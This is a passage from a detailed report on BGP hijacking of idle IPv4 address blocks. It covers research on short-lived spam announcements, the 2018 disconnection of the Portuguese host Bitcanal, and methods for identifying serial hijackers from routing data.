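Legacy blocks can stay dormant even under a registry contract. Dormant legacy blocks under contract contain more than twice as many addresses as those without one, but the holders with contracts are in touch with the registry and can sign ROAs.

### 712 blocks on Spamhaus's list

*Stop, DROP, and ROA* (Oliver, Akiwate and colleagues, 2022) studied the 712 blocks that Spamhaus added to the DROP list between June 2019 and March 2022. Spamhaus had labelled around a third of them hijacked, a category that includes registration fraud. Another 40 (6%) were unallocated, meaning no registry had given them to anyone. The researchers set aside 45 blocks connected with two disputes at AFRINIC, which made up almost half of the listed address space. That left 179 hijacked blocks.

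Most of the hijacked space had been idle. Networks had announced 81% of it on only some of the 300 days before it was listed, and just 7% on every day. According to Oliver-Dowling's thesis, on which the paper draws, more than half of the space stayed off the list for over two months after the hijacker first announced it. Listing had an effect, with 71% of the hijacked blocks disappearing from the routing table within 30 days. Legacy space was overrepresented. It makes up about 34% of all IPv4 space, but the thesis gives its share of the hijacked space as 42% in one place and 52% in another.

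Only three of the 179 blocks (1.7%) had a ROA before Spamhaus listed them, from which Oliver and colleagues inferred that hijackers usually prefer unsigned space. That may be true, but abandoned blocks also have nobody to sign them. In March 2022, 18% of allocated but unannounced space had a ROA that named a real network. Amazon, Prudential Insurance and Alibaba held 70% of that signed space. Without them the share falls to about 6%, so the 1.7% figure is much weaker evidence that ROAs deter hijackers than it first appears.

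The three signed blocks show how the protection fails. The alleged hijacker seems to have controlled the ROAs for two of them, since the authorised network changed whenever the announcing network did. The third, 132.255.0.0/22, had a ROA for AS263692, a network in Peru that stopped announcing it in July 2020. In December the block reappeared with AS263692 as its stated origin, but the route ran through two Russian networks, and validation software accepted it. Six unsigned blocks followed the same pattern.

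The researchers also found that unannounced blocks with no ROA totaled the equivalent of thirty /8s, or roughly 500 million addresses, and that ARIN's region accounted for 61% of them.

### Protecting a block that nobody uses

A holder that still exists can protect an idle block with little effort by announcing it, as the US Department of Defense did through AS8003, or by signing a ROA for AS0. Some holders may hesitate to sign one because it shows that they aren't using the addresses, and registries have tried to reclaim unused space. Keeping the contact details current and renewing the old domain would have protected Link Telecom from this particular impersonation.

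If the holder has vanished, only the registry can act. RIPE NCC's *Verification of Legacy Resource Holders without Contract* announced a plan to contact and verify these holders by October 2026. Once the registry has verified a holder, it takes part in every later change to the record, so an impostor can't alter it without another check. If the registry can't verify a holder, it marks the block as unverified, which should prompt a transit provider to ask more questions. APNIC's policy goes further by letting the registry reclaim legacy space when a holder doesn't respond, according to jordipalet (2025), a participant in RIPE's policy discussions.

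APNIC and LACNIC also publish AS0 statements for space they haven't allocated. They keep these apart from their main RPKI data and advise networks not to filter on them automatically. Oliver and colleagues found no sign in March 2022 that any network they examined did so.

Many legacy holders could sign a contract but choose not to. Oliver-Dowling explains that signing with ARIN or AFRINIC means giving up legacy rights, which are stronger than an ordinary registry member's. Holders also get much of what they need without signing. Curran (2025), ARIN's chief executive, says the registry gives every legacy holder record updates and reverse DNS for free, and requires an agreement and fees only for RPKI and authenticated routing-registry entries. Lone says some organisations in RIPE NCC's region have working networks but lack the documents needed to sign a contract.

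Oliver-Dowling suspected that hijackers were targeting legacy space at ARIN and AFRINIC because of the contract requirement. Of the 106 legacy blocks on the DROP list, 96 came from those two registries. But much of the world's legacy space is in ARIN's region, and an AFRINIC insider's theft of blocks probably inflated the AFRINIC count.

Contracts are no longer the main obstacle to RPKI coverage in North America. In April 2026, 1,547 million of ARIN's 1,651 million allocated IPv4 addresses were under agreement, but only 790 million were covered by ROAs. About 104 million addresses were ineligible for RPKI because their holders hadn't signed a contract, while about 757 million were eligible but had no ROA.

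## Short-lived announcements used to send spam

The attacker who stole Link Telecom's blocks kept them in the routing table for months, which gave Spamhaus time to list them and the company time to complain. A spammer who only wants to deliver mail can drop a block much sooner. In *Understanding the Network-Level Behavior of Spammers* (2006), Ramachandran and Feamster described senders who announced a block, sent spam from it and withdrew the route shortly afterwards, a practice they called "BGP spectrum agility". Later papers call these senders "fly-by spammers".

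The route has to stay up only for the seconds it takes to deliver each message. Blocklists work because an address that has sent spam is likely to send more. Byington (2008), in *Spammers and BGP*, pointed out that the lists would stop working if spammers could break this pattern. A spammer who moves to a different idle block every few hours does break it, because the new addresses have no bad record and the spammer has left by the time a list operator adds them.

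Complaints fail for a similar reason. By the time a recipient investigates the message, the address is no longer routed, and the registry record lists a holder who had nothing to do with it. Archived routing data would show which network made the announcement, but Ramachandran and Feamster noted that most operators didn't monitor such routes in real time.

### One spam trap, 2004 to 2005

For their study, Ramachandran and Feamster registered a domain with no real email users, so everything it received was spam. From August 2004 to December 2005, it received more than 10 million messages. The mail server recorded each sender's IP address, traced the path to it and looked it up on eight blocklists when the message arrived. A monitor on the same network logged route changes, so the researchers could compare each message's arrival time with the period when the route to its sender was announced.

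The researchers found a small but persistent group of apparent hijackers. To their surprise, three of the most persistent short-lived routes each covered a /8 block, which has almost 16.8 million addresses. The routes originated from internet providers in Indiana, Bulgaria and Japan. On 30 September 2005, a route to 61.0.0.0/8 appeared, spam arrived from addresses inside the block, and the route vanished, all within 15 minutes.

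Announcing even a block as large as a /8 disturbs almost nobody, because traffic for the smaller blocks that other networks already announce inside it still follows the more specific routes. The /8 route attracts only traffic for addresses that no other network is announcing. Byington gave the example of a /16 in which other networks were announcing only four blocks. Someone who announced the whole /16 could have used an unannounced /17 inside it, with 32,768 addresses, without interrupting anyone's service.

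Ramachandran and Feamster saw two more advantages in announcing a very large block. The sender could spread mail across a huge number of addresses, and most of the sending addresses appeared at the spam trap only once. Other networks were also less likely to filter out a route to a very large block than to a small one.

The technique accounted for little of the spam. In an earlier technical report on the same project, Ramachandran and Feamster estimated from a ten-day sample that about 10% of spam came over routes that lasted less than a day. The published paper used data from September to December 2005 and lowered the figure to about 1%, rising to as much as 10% when the technique was used more heavily. Both figures count every message that coincided with a short-lived route, including ordinary spam from networks with unstable connections. In *Spamming with BGP Spectrum Agility*, a set of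 slides for a meeting of network operators, Ramachandran and Feamster wrote that some of these routes were clearly intentional and that others "might be flapping" (repeatedly going up and down). Many of the networks that sent the most spam over short-lived routes didn't appear to be hijacking anything. The 1% is therefore better read as an upper limit on the average share of hijack spam at this trap.

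Blocklists included these senders less often than others. About half of the addresses behind short-lived routes were on at least one of the eight lists when their mail arrived, compared with about 80% for spam in general. Only about 30% were on more than one list, whereas 80% of the spam from a known botnet (a network of infected computers under one controller) came from addresses on two or more. Most of the botnet's machines contacted the trap only once, so they had presumably been sending spam to other people as well.

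It is surprising that even half of the addresses were listed, because an address in unused space that first became reachable a few minutes earlier should have no record. Some lists cover whole ranges, and a spammer may have used the same /8 before, but it is also possible that many of these machines were ordinary spam sources on permanently announced networks.

### Was the timing a coincidence?

*Behavioral Characteristics of Spammers and Their Network Reachability Properties*, by Duan, Gopalan and Yuan, points out that any message, spam or not, has to arrive while a route to its sender is up. The paper compares spammers with legitimate senders using more than 25 million messages, more than 18 million of them spam, sent to Florida State University from late August to late October 2005. Routes to networks that sent only legitimate mail were more often short-lived than routes to networks that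 sent only spam, but about 1.5% of spam arrived over routes that had lasted less than a day, compared with 0.5% of legitimate mail. The spam figure roughly agrees with the 1% from the spam trap, but short routes also have innocent causes, since some legitimate mail arrived over them.

Duan and colleagues found a clearer difference when they measured how long each block was visible over the two months. About 6% of the networks that sent only spam were visible for a week or less, compared with about 2% of the others. One /20 appeared at about 2 a.m. on 11 October, sent spam from 7 a.m. to 5 p.m., disappeared the next morning and never came back. The researchers concluded that spammers were more likely to use a block once, briefly, than to keep announcing and withdrawing the same one. But the spam-only networks sent just 8% of all the spam, and a brief appearance doesn't show whether the block's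 holder had agreed to the announcement.

Byington's objection concerned the /8s. If an engineer announces 61.0.0.0/8 by mistake and spam arrives from an address in that range, this doesn't prove that the spammer used the announcement when the address also belongs to a smaller, permanently announced block, because replies will follow the smaller block's route. Spam from that range was common anyway. On one of Byington's systems, the range accounted for 0.6% of all mail connections in a month, and nearly all of those were attempts to deliver spam.

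The objection is strong against the examples, because the published evidence shows only that spam came from somewhere inside a /8 while the /8 was visible. It is weaker against the 1% estimate. Ramachandran and Feamster wrote that they limited that analysis to four months because matching each address to its most specific route took so much computation, which implies that they did the matching. They also reported that many of the senders' addresses were in space that nobody was otherwise announcing, and that 60% to 80% of the machines didn't respond to traces in February 2006. The first observation is good evidence of hijacking, but the second is weak because a home computer that is switched off doesn't respond either.

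Byington then looked for the practice directly. His software matched each incoming mail connection to its most specific route and flagged the route if its origin, or any pair of neighbouring networks on its path, was new. Over 40 days in 2008 it checked about 350,000 connections, 97% of which the servers rejected as spam. It raised an alert every three or four days, and each one that he traced had an ordinary explanation. For example, one /17 was visible for only ten minutes, but the network announcing it also permanently announced the /16 that contained it.

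If 1% of spam had still come over short-lived routes, about 3,400 of those connections would have used one. The two measurements aren't quite comparable, because Byington looked for routes that lasted less than two hours, and Ramachandran and Feamster for routes that lasted less than a day. Byington also acknowledged that his filters might have removed real cases, or that the spammers might have avoided his servers. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the technique was common in 2008.

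In *SpamTracer* (2013), a first attempt to repeat the 2006 study on a larger scale, Vervier and Thonnard also found little evidence of short-lived hijacks used to send spam. They monitored networks that had sent spam to traps run by the security company Symantec between April and September 2011. Of 31,642 networks with some routing anomaly, their system flagged 81 as possible hijacks, and they judged 61 of those harmless. The owner of one network confirmed a hijack, but it had lasted for months. They concluded that fly-by spammers did not seem to be a significant threat at the time.

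In the Bulgarian case, the spam matched the announcements, but the holder had apparently authorised them. This led Vervier and colleagues to question the results of the earlier studies.

### 391,444 blocks in 18 months

The same group soon found much better evidence in *Mind Your Blocks* (Vervier, Thonnard and Dacier, 2015), using an improved version of SpamTracer on data from January 2013 to June 2014. Symantec's traps were receiving about 3.5 million spam messages a day from about 24,000 blocks. SpamTracer could monitor only about 8,000 blocks a day, so it took a sample every hour and gave priority to blocks that had entered the routing table within the previous 24 hours.

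It monitored each block for seven days after the spam arrived. Every day it traced the path traffic took to the block and collected the announced paths from six public route collectors around the world. The design assumes that a short hijack will end within the week, so the researchers will see the route disappear or change back. A longer hijack might cause no visible change during that time.

The system scored each block for several kinds of change, such as a second origin, a new path, a loss of contact or a detour through different countries. To compare the paths on two consecutive days, it used the Jaccard index, which is the number of networks on both paths divided by the number on either:

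J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two paths of four networks differ in one network, they share three out of five networks, and the index is 0.6. If they share none, it is 0. A weighted average then combined the separate scores into one number between 0 and 1.

Of the 391,444 blocks, 31% scored below about 0.25, and the researchers considered them very likely harmless. Another 69% scored between 0.25 and 0.75, where the data weren't enough to distinguish hijacks from ordinary changes. The remaining 437 blocks (0.11%) scored higher, and the researchers investigated them by hand using archived routing tables, registry records, Spamhaus's DROP list and operators' mailing lists.

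Of the 437 blocks, 373 were rejected. Most of those had dropped out of the routing table for a few hours or days and later returned, and others had scored highly because of gaps in the traces. The remaining 64 had all been idle, then were visible for one to six days of the monitoring week before vanishing for good. Of these, 92% had a false origin behind a genuine transit provider. For the other 8%, the stated origin was the holder's own network, but the path ran through a transit provider that the holder had apparently never used.

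The announcements of the 64 blocks involved only seven false origins and three false transit providers. The researchers searched the archives for other blocks that these networks had announced during the 18 months and found 2,591 with the same pattern, for a total of 2,655 suspected hijacks, or almost five a day. None of the additional blocks had sent spam to the traps.

### Brief hijacks of idle blocks

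About 85.5% of the suspected hijacks lasted less than a day, and 98.7% lasted no more than a week. The remaining 35 lasted up to eight months and 20 days. The shortest hijack lasted 29 minutes.

The short-lived announcements came in two phases. Between February and May 2013, 58 blocks sent 4,149 messages to the spam traps, and the mail closely followed the announcements. The messages linked to 1,174 domain names that led to servers inside the same blocks, so the spammers were also hosting the advertised websites there. They had usually registered the names a few days before the hijack. As in the Bulgarian case, none of the messages matched a known botnet.

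From June 2013 to June 2014, the remaining 2,562 short hijacks instead occurred in groups of two to four blocks that appeared and disappeared together. At least two blocks were always active, and some groups started seconds after the previous one ended. This pattern looks automated. Vervier and colleagues found no malicious traffic from any of these blocks. They suggested that someone was using the blocks to move servers around, such as those that control a botnet, but said they had no conclusive evidence.

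The hijackers preferred idle space with a proper registration. Of the briefly hijacked blocks, 86% had never appeared in the public routing data before, and half of the others had been out of the routing table for more than two years. About 68% had been registered before 1997, when records were often poor. All of the blocks were registered to an organisation, which matters because many networks automatically discard routes to unallocated space. The researchers looked up the holders of 100 blocks and found that 41% seemed to have gone out of business and 59% seemed to be still operating, so spammers could also use an active organisation's block if nobody was watching it.

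Only 13 of the 2,655 blocks ended up on blocklists, according to conference slides by Vervier and colleagues. That comparison exaggerates the failure, since list operators had little reason to add blocks from which nobody had seen any abuse. The 64 blocks that did send spam are a fairer test. Spamhaus listed nine of them (14%): seven of the 58 short-lived ones before the hijack ended and two of the six long-lived ones within two days. Listing a block afterwards would have achieved little because the hijackers almost never used the same one twice.

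Argus, a public hijack detection system, did no better and reported none of the 2,655 cases. It compared new routes with its model of the internet, then tested whether the addresses responded. Idle blocks had no earlier route to compare with, so Argus accepted the new ones. None of the blocks had a ROA, but ROAs covered only about 4% of IPv4 space at the time, so this is weak evidence that the hijackers deliberately avoided blocks with ROAs.

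### What the transit provider confirmed

A transit provider confirmed 793 of the hijacks, about 30%. These covered 16 months and included 770 of the short hijacks and 23 of the 35 long ones. After many complaints about spam, the provider had discovered that a customer was announcing blocks that didn't belong to the customer. The customer was working with a spammer apparently based in Russia. The provider ended the contract.

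The other 1,862 cases are inferences from the routing pattern and the networks involved. Vervier and colleagues acknowledged that they had no "bullet proof evidence" of wrongdoing, and the Bulgarian case shows that a suspicious network may have the holder's permission. But leasing is a poor explanation for most of these announcements, because hundreds of unrelated holders, many of them apparently defunct, would have had to rent out blocks that had never been in use, a few at a time and for less than a day. There is therefore strong evidence that hijacks took place, though their exact number is uncertain. How the hijackers used the blocks that sent no spam is still unknown.

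The count also isn't an estimate of all such hijacks. The researchers did not individually investigate the more than 268,000 blocks with middling scores. They described their results as proof that the practice existed and expected their data to contain more cases.

The spammers were vulnerable because only a small number of networks were behind the hijacks. A provider can stop hundreds of hijacks by disconnecting one customer, as happened later when the Portuguese host Bitcanal was disconnected.

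### How much of the 2006 account held up

The 58 blocks from early 2013 confirm the basic sequence of announcing, sending and withdrawing, although their routes typically lasted hours rather than ten minutes. Vervier and colleagues also grouped the messages from all 64 spamming blocks into 30 campaigns by shared features, such as links and domain registrations. Three campaigns moved from one hijacked block to another. The largest of these sent 662 messages from 12 blocks over about 12 weeks but was active on only 24 days.

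About 93% of the short hijacks in 2013 were of /24s, and the largest block was a /17, which is 512 times smaller than the /8s in the 2006 account. Spammers in 2013 changed addresses by moving between small blocks, whereas those in the 2006 account scattered their mail across one huge block. The published data can't show whether spammers changed their methods in the meantime or whether, as Byington's objection suggests, some of the /8 routes were mistakes that happened to coincide with ordinary spam.

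Both studies found that blocklists were less effective against these senders and that the senders contributed little of the total spam. The 64 blocks sent the traps just under 5,000 messages in 18 months, while the traps received about 3.5 million a day. Even if SpamTracer missed most of the hijacks, their share of the spam would be far below 1%. According to Ramachandran and Feamster, most spam in 2005 came from botnets, which needed no control over routing.

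The SpamTracer measurements stop in June 2014, so they can't show whether spammers still use short-lived announcements. The hijacks in the 2022 study of the DROP list often lasted much longer. Hijackers may have changed their methods, or Spamhaus may rarely notice a block that is announced and withdrawn within a day. Spammers also have less need to risk hijacking if they can rent a fresh block with the holder's permission.

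## Bitcanal's hijacks and its disconnection in 2018

Bitcanal, a Portuguese web host that also did business as Ebony Horizon, hijacked other organisations' address blocks for years and apparently sold or leased them to spammers soon afterwards, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2018). Much of the space had belonged to companies that no longer existed. Security researchers blamed Bitcanal for the suspected theft of millions of addresses. Transit providers and exchanges stopped doing business with it one by one, and in July 2018 it lost its connection to the wider internet.

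Bitcanal made little effort to hide its hijacks. It announced other people's blocks under its own network numbers, so anyone who looked up a route could see where it came from, whereas the attacker in the Link Telecom case posed as the victim. Doug Madory noted in APNIC's *Shutting down the BGP Hijack Factory* (2018) that Spamhaus had blacklisted four of Bitcanal's network numbers (AS197426, AS3266, AS200775 and AS42229).

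By June 2018 AS3266 was originating the hijacked routes. Its only neighbour was AS197426, which connected it to the rest of the internet. In *AS3266*, the message that set off the disconnection, Guilmette (2018) warned that transit providers might claim to serve only AS197426 and know nothing about AS3266. That would have been a poor excuse, because every route from AS3266 reached them with both AS numbers in its path.

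### From four blocks to about 300

*Profiling BGP Serial Hijackers*, by Testart, Richter and colleagues, used five years of routing data to reconstruct which address blocks AS197426 had announced. AS197426 originated four blocks in January 2014, 15 in February and almost 50 by October. It peaked at about 300 in mid-2016, when it was making an average of 2.5 changes a day to the set. By the time it disappeared in July 2018, it had announced 1,495 different blocks. AS3266 announced almost 1,200 over about three years, most of them briefly. Some blocks may be in both totals.

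These totals include blocks that Bitcanal was entitled to announce. It had its own address space, and a related business leased out blocks, which would also cause some turnover. The figure of 1,495 is therefore an upper limit on the hijacks by AS197426.

The first public report of hijacking by AS197426 appeared in September 2014, when the network had fewer than 50 blocks. The report described idle address space belonging to various organisations. Another report followed in January 2015. Most of the network's growth came after both reports.

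Some of the victims still existed. In 2014 Bitcanal announced 206.218.64.0/22, a block of 1,024 addresses that belonged to the attorney general of Texas. KrebsOnSecurity also mentions addresses managed by the US Department of Defense.

A later case involved a Chinese online retailer, Beijing Jingdong 360 Degree E-commerce. The retailer's network, AS131486, normally announced 101.124.0.0/16, which has 65,536 addresses. Bitcanal announced 101.124.128.0/18, which lies inside it. Bitcanal's route covered 16,384 addresses, a quarter of the block, from 101.124.128.0 to 101.124.191.255. Because routers prefer the more specific route, packets for that quarter went to Bitcanal, and packets for the other three quarters still went to the retailer. (The Register's *BGP hijacker booted off the Internet's backbone* (2018) put the number of addresses at around 64,000, which is the size of the whole /16.)

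Any servers the retailer had in that quarter would have become unreachable from much of the internet. If it had none there, it could easily have missed the hijack, because the rest of its block worked normally. A ROA naming AS131486 would have made Bitcanal's route invalid, but few networks checked routes against ROAs at the time.

### What Bitcanal sold

Guilmette accused Bitcanal's owner, João Silveira, of subletting the company's own legitimate addresses to "snowshoe" spammers, who spread their mail over many addresses so that no single one attracts attention. He also accused Silveira of reselling hijacked addresses to them.

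Silveira's name was also on the original registration of ip4transfer.net, a site that advertised large blocks for lease and listed the same telephone number as Bitcanal's home page. Much of the site's text explained what to expect when leasing, including that Spamhaus might list a block. Guilmette told KrebsOnSecurity that legitimate brokers had no need to write so much about Spamhaus. That is suggestive at most, since anyone who rents out used addresses will get questions about blocklists. Spamhaus' own records are stronger evidence. It had listed virtually all of Bitcanal's address ranges before the disconnection, and Doug Madory counted 103 Spamhaus listings related to the company, going back to 2014.

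### DE-CIX acts alone

The German internet exchange DE-CIX expelled Bitcanal in 2017, a year before anyone else is known to have done so. Testart and colleagues describe how DE-CIX gathered and analysed evidence, contacted Bitcanal and then suspended its service. Guilmette believed that pressure from Spamhaus had prompted the expulsion, and pointed to a Dutch news report from April 2017.

Thomas King of DE-CIX explained how the exchange handles suspected hijacks in a message that Nussbacher (2018) quoted in the same NANOG thread as Guilmette's accusation. Members report them, and DE-CIX investigates. On a few occasions the cause had been a configuration error, which the exchange helped to fix. As a last resort, it had expelled a small number of "permanent and notorious rule breakers".

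A year after Bitcanal's expulsion, Job Snijders, an engineer at the transit provider NTT, checked by hand and found it at six other exchanges: AMS-IX in Amsterdam, LINX in London, FranceIX in Paris, ECIX in Frankfurt, ESPANIX in Spain and GigaPIX in Portugal (Snijders, 2018).

### Fifteen days in the summer of 2018

Guilmette's message reached the NANOG list on the evening of 25 June 2018, American time. A public lookup page run by Hurricane Electric showed 39 routes from AS3266 that he considered hijacks. Fuller data from RIPE NCC raised the count to about 130 routes and 224,512 addresses, or 877 /24s. Guilmette thought it self-evident that everything AS3266 announced was stolen, apart from some blocks beginning with 213. He didn't argue the case for each block, so his count could have included a few authorised ones.

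He named three transit providers, Cogent, GTT and Level3, which by his reading supplied more than three quarters of Bitcanal's IPv4 connectivity. He started with them because, if they dropped Bitcanal, the cost and embarrassment of carrying it would fall on smaller companies, which he expected to be easier to persuade.

GTT took less than two days. On 27 June Davenport (2018) wrote that the company had dealt with any offending parties and considered the matter resolved. Madory says that Cogent also disconnected Bitcanal immediately, but Paseka (2018), who had been watching the company's connections since the thread began, saw it behind Cogent alone for a while after GTT had left. (Level3 made no statement in the thread, but its route must have gone by then too.)

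Bitcanal then found a new provider, the Belgian company BICS, which carried its traffic for a few days and dropped it after learning of its reputation. Three /22 blocks that Bitcanal had been announcing moved to a German company, Meerfarbig, which also disconnected its new customer once it learned where the customer had come from. Neither company seems to have looked into Bitcanal's history beforehand, though a web search would have been enough.

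Bitcanal then lost its connections to internet exchanges. Its addresses at LINX stopped responding on 5 July and those at FranceIX on 6 July, according to Paseka. Korsbäck (2018) reported that by 9 July it had also gone from AMS-IX and its member list. Madory writes that removing Bitcanal from LINX and AMS-IX took coordination behind the scenes, and he thanks Snijders for help with his account. Guilmette gave Snijders much of the credit in a comment under KrebsOnSecurity's article.

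On the afternoon of 9 July, Korsbäck could find only two IPv4 /24s and one IPv6 block from Bitcanal. His network reached them through Telia, then Cogent, then a Portuguese transit provider called IP Telecom. Cogent had dropped Bitcanal as a customer but was still carrying its routes, which IP Telecom passed on. Cogent apparently hadn't filtered Bitcanal's network numbers.

Within about twenty minutes, another operator, Phil Lavin, pointed out that Hurricane Electric was also still advertising Bitcanal's routes to its own customers. In Madory's data, those routes disappear at 16:46 UTC, roughly an hour after Lavin's message. Madory describes this as Hurricane Electric "de-peering" Bitcanal, or ending a direct connection with it. Mosher (2018), an engineer at Hurricane Electric, explained it slightly differently, saying that the company had stopped accepting Bitcanal's announcements, which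 had come from the route servers at GigaPIX and ESPANIX. A route server collects routes from the members of an exchange and passes them to the others, so a member can reach many networks through one connection. Mosher's version is probably more exact, because he was describing his own company's network.

IP Telecom ended its service to Bitcanal at 11:40 UTC on 10 July. Bitcanal's IPv6 route was withdrawn at 16:04 UTC. Bitcanal was apparently still connected to ESPANIX, but without a transit provider it could reach only networks that would accept its routes there.

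Testart and colleagues date the last transit disconnection to 9 July and say that AS197426 hasn't been visible since. Madory's date is more likely to be right, because he gives the time to the minute and published within a day or so of the event. The dates may differ because the later study discarded any route seen by five or fewer of the networks that supply the public data.

### Why it took almost four years

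The disconnection came 15 days after Guilmette posted his message, and three years and ten months after the first public report. The basic facts had been available all along, and Guilmette pointed out that anyone could find them by searching the web for "Bitcanal" and "hijack".

Money is the most obvious explanation. Bitcanal paid its transit providers, while the hijacks harmed the holders of the blocks and the people who received the spam. McBride (2018) wrote in the thread that companies making money from a hijacker wouldn't do anything about it, but he was talking about a different network, AS205869. He said it was hijacking 25 blocks at the time and that its providers included Telecom Italia and Telia.

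Greed may not explain all of this. Tinka (2018) imagined a salesperson signing up a well-known spammer and handing the order to a technical team with no time to look into it. A provider could then help a hijacker without anyone deciding to. Another factor was an old attitude in the industry, which Ramasubramanian (2018) sarcastically summed up as "we are not the internet police". Nussbacher joked that the hijacks couldn't be happening because Cogent and Level3 had both signed MANRS, a set of voluntary routing security commitments that includes filtering.

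GTT removed Bitcanal within two days of a public complaint, which supports this explanation because it shows that technical difficulty hadn't held GTT back. The complaint changed the incentives because Guilmette named the companies in front of their customers and peers and asked those customers to demand an answer.

His message also gave the total. Testart and colleagues observe that complaints about hijacks usually concern one event, most often involving the complaining operator's own address blocks. A provider that receives such a complaint can have that one route withdrawn and close the ticket. Showing that the problem is the customer, rather than a single route, requires a count of hijacks across many victims.

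The exchanges also held back because they saw themselves as neutral. An exchange doesn't usually judge what its members send each other. Snijders disagreed, writing that "connectivity is connectivity" and that the exchanges were therefore as much at fault as any transit provider.

FranceIX's chief technology officer, Muyal (2018), replied that the exchange's route servers filtered announcements against routing registries and would have blocked the routes on Guilmette's list, and that Bitcanal wasn't announcing anything through them. Feurdean (2018), an operator who received routes from FranceIX, confirmed that all the Bitcanal routes he had seen that morning came from transit providers.

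Snijders was not reassured. He said that Bitcanal was known to submit false entries to the registries used to build such filters, and that he had reported this several times over the years. A spammer needs a hijacked route only for the length of a campaign, usually a few hours, so a clean result in the morning didn't rule out a hijack that afternoon. FranceIX's filters would apparently have stopped the 130 or so routes on the list, but they couldn't protect its members if Bitcanal hijacked another block after submitting a false entry for it.

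Several exchanges also had no way to check an accusation when Madory and others contacted them, because they had kept no records of the routes their route servers had handled and no traffic captures. Without this evidence, an exchange that required proof of bad behaviour had little basis for expelling a member.

News of expulsions also spread poorly. In June 2018, at least eight months after DE-CIX had acted, one operator in the thread had only "heard" about it. Mike Hammett, another participant, assumed that no authoritative list of known hijackers existed, and Tinka agreed that he wouldn't know who was on one. Bitcanal was also listing itself as a member of the Toronto exchange TorIX in PeeringDB, the directory operators consult when choosing whom to connect with. In a message Snijders quoted, Stephen Fulton said that the listing was false and that he had told PeeringDB so several years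 earlier but got no reply.

Spamhaus had already published a list that included Bitcanal's network numbers, so the lack of a shared list explains less than it might seem to. It isn't clear that a second list would have changed the behavior of providers that didn't consult the first, or that consulted it and continued as before.

### Madory's lessons for exchanges

Madory drew three lessons. First, an exchange can disconnect a member to avoid future risk even if no abuse took place across that exchange. He asked whether others would have dropped Bitcanal, or at least begun to watch it, if they had known what DE-CIX did in 2017. Second, he argued that exchanges are no longer neutral carriers and are partly responsible, because a hijacker can use one to connect to many networks that rarely monitor the routes they receive from peers. Third, an exchange that requires evidence should collect it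 and have a procedure for reviewing it when somebody makes a reasonable inquiry.

The third lesson is the easiest to defend, and the first depends on it. Some of the hijacks reported to DE-CIX were honest mistakes, so an exchange that expelled members on reputation alone would eventually expel an innocent one. Bitcanal was an easy case because its record of hijacks was so long. To judge a network with only two or three suspicious announcements, an exchange would need archived routes, which several exchanges didn't have.

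### Silveira's reply, and what came back

A few days before Bitcanal was disconnected, Silveira told KrebsOnSecurity by email that the accusations were unfair. He suggested that one or two customers had abused his network and injected the bad routes. "I am not the problem", he wrote, adding that a public trial wouldn't solve the hijacking problem and that the people responsible would continue.

Customers may have chosen some of the blocks, but that doesn't clear Bitcanal. It kept announcing the routes under its own autonomous system numbers for years after the first public reports, and a host that learns of such a customer can cut it off. At best, the company was guilty of prolonged neglect rather than deliberate theft. Silveira was right that removing one company wouldn't end the practice, since other networks were also hijacking address space, including the hijacker that McBride had described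 on 28 June.

Some of the address space also remained in use after Bitcanal lost its connections. A network called Routed Solutions, AS39536, was on paper a customer of Bitcanal, though its registration listed Bitcanal as the administrative contact. It went offline when Bitcanal lost its transit, but at least one of its blocks soon returned through another provider, M247. Madory doesn't say that this block was stolen, or that the three that moved to Meerfarbig were. They may have belonged to customers who needed a new host. Either way, a disconnected network's customers can take their blocks to another provider, which then has to make its own inquiries.

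Ebony Horizon was also recognised by RIPE NCC as a broker for IPv4 transfers, and the disconnection didn't affect that status. Either side could end the broker agreement with a month's notice. On 11 July, the day after IP Telecom disconnected Bitcanal, Guilmette (2018), in *Bitcanal*, asked on a RIPE mailing list whom he should contact to have the agreement terminated.

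## Recognising serial hijackers from years of routing data

A single announcement rarely shows whether a network made a mistake or habitually takes other people's address space. In a 2019 study, Testart and colleagues therefore judged networks by everything they had announced over five years. Their reconstruction of Bitcanal's history was one case study in this work, which looked for other networks that behaved the same way. They called such networks serial hijackers.

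### Five years of snapshots

Several hundred networks send copies of their routes to public collectors run by RIPE NCC and the RouteViews project. The researchers used these feeds to reconstruct the global routing table at five-minute intervals from the start of 2014 to the end of 2018, producing 525,888 snapshots. Each snapshot lists address blocks, the network that originated each one, and how many feeds contained that pair. A route's visibility is the share of feeds that contain it. The researchers discarded routes found in five or fewer feeds, which they attributed to local adjustments and errors.

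They also needed examples of likely hijackers and legitimate networks. In five years of messages on the NANOG mailing list, they found 23 networks that operators had repeatedly accused of hijacking. For comparison, they took members of MANRS, the voluntary routing security scheme, and added well-known networks chosen by hand, such as large internet providers, cloud companies and universities. Of these comparison networks, 217 had announced at least ten blocks during the five years.

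### How the hijackers' announcements differed

Many of the hijackers announced blocks intermittently, whereas legitimate networks almost never stopped once they had started. AS133955, for example, was active in 2015, announced nothing in 2016 and returned in mid-2017 with more blocks than before.

The hijackers also replaced their blocks quickly. The measure of this turnover was the median number of blocks a network announced at one time, divided by the number of different blocks it had ever announced. A network that always announces the same 50 blocks scores 1, while one that announces 50 at a time but goes through 1,000 over the years scores 0.05.

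The hijackers' median announcement lasted about 27 days in total, compared with 264 days for the legitimate networks. But no cut-off separated the two groups well, because legitimate networks also make brief announcements. In 2015, for example, AS7922, a large legitimate network, temporarily split its blocks into smaller ones to deal with an infrastructure problem. Such adjustments usually reach few other networks, whereas a spammer needs a route that reaches mail servers everywhere. Duration therefore became useful when combined with visibility. About half of the highly visible IPv4 blocks from AS57129, one of the 23 hijackers, were announced for less than 50 days, while more than half of those from AS7922 were announced for over 1,000 days.

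Most networks operate in one part of the world and get their addresses from one regional registry. A hijacker takes whatever is available, so its blocks tend to come from several. The researchers measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is best known as a measure of income inequality. If x₁ to x₅ are the shares of a network's blocks that come from each of the five registries, the coefficient is

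G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all ten pairs of registries) / 5

If every block comes from RIPE NCC, the shares are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Four of the ten pairs differ by 1 and the other six are equal, so G is 4/5, or 0.8, the highest possible value. If half the blocks come from RIPE NCC, 30% from ARIN and 20% from APNIC, the differences add up to 2.6 and G is 0.52. If each registry supplies a fifth, G is 0.

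The last trait was brief conflicts over who originates a block. Legitimate networks sometimes announce the same block as another network, often for long periods and by agreement, but the hijackers' conflicts were nearly all short. Like other checks that look for two origins, this one misses squatting.

### 23 hijackers and 17,000 decision trees

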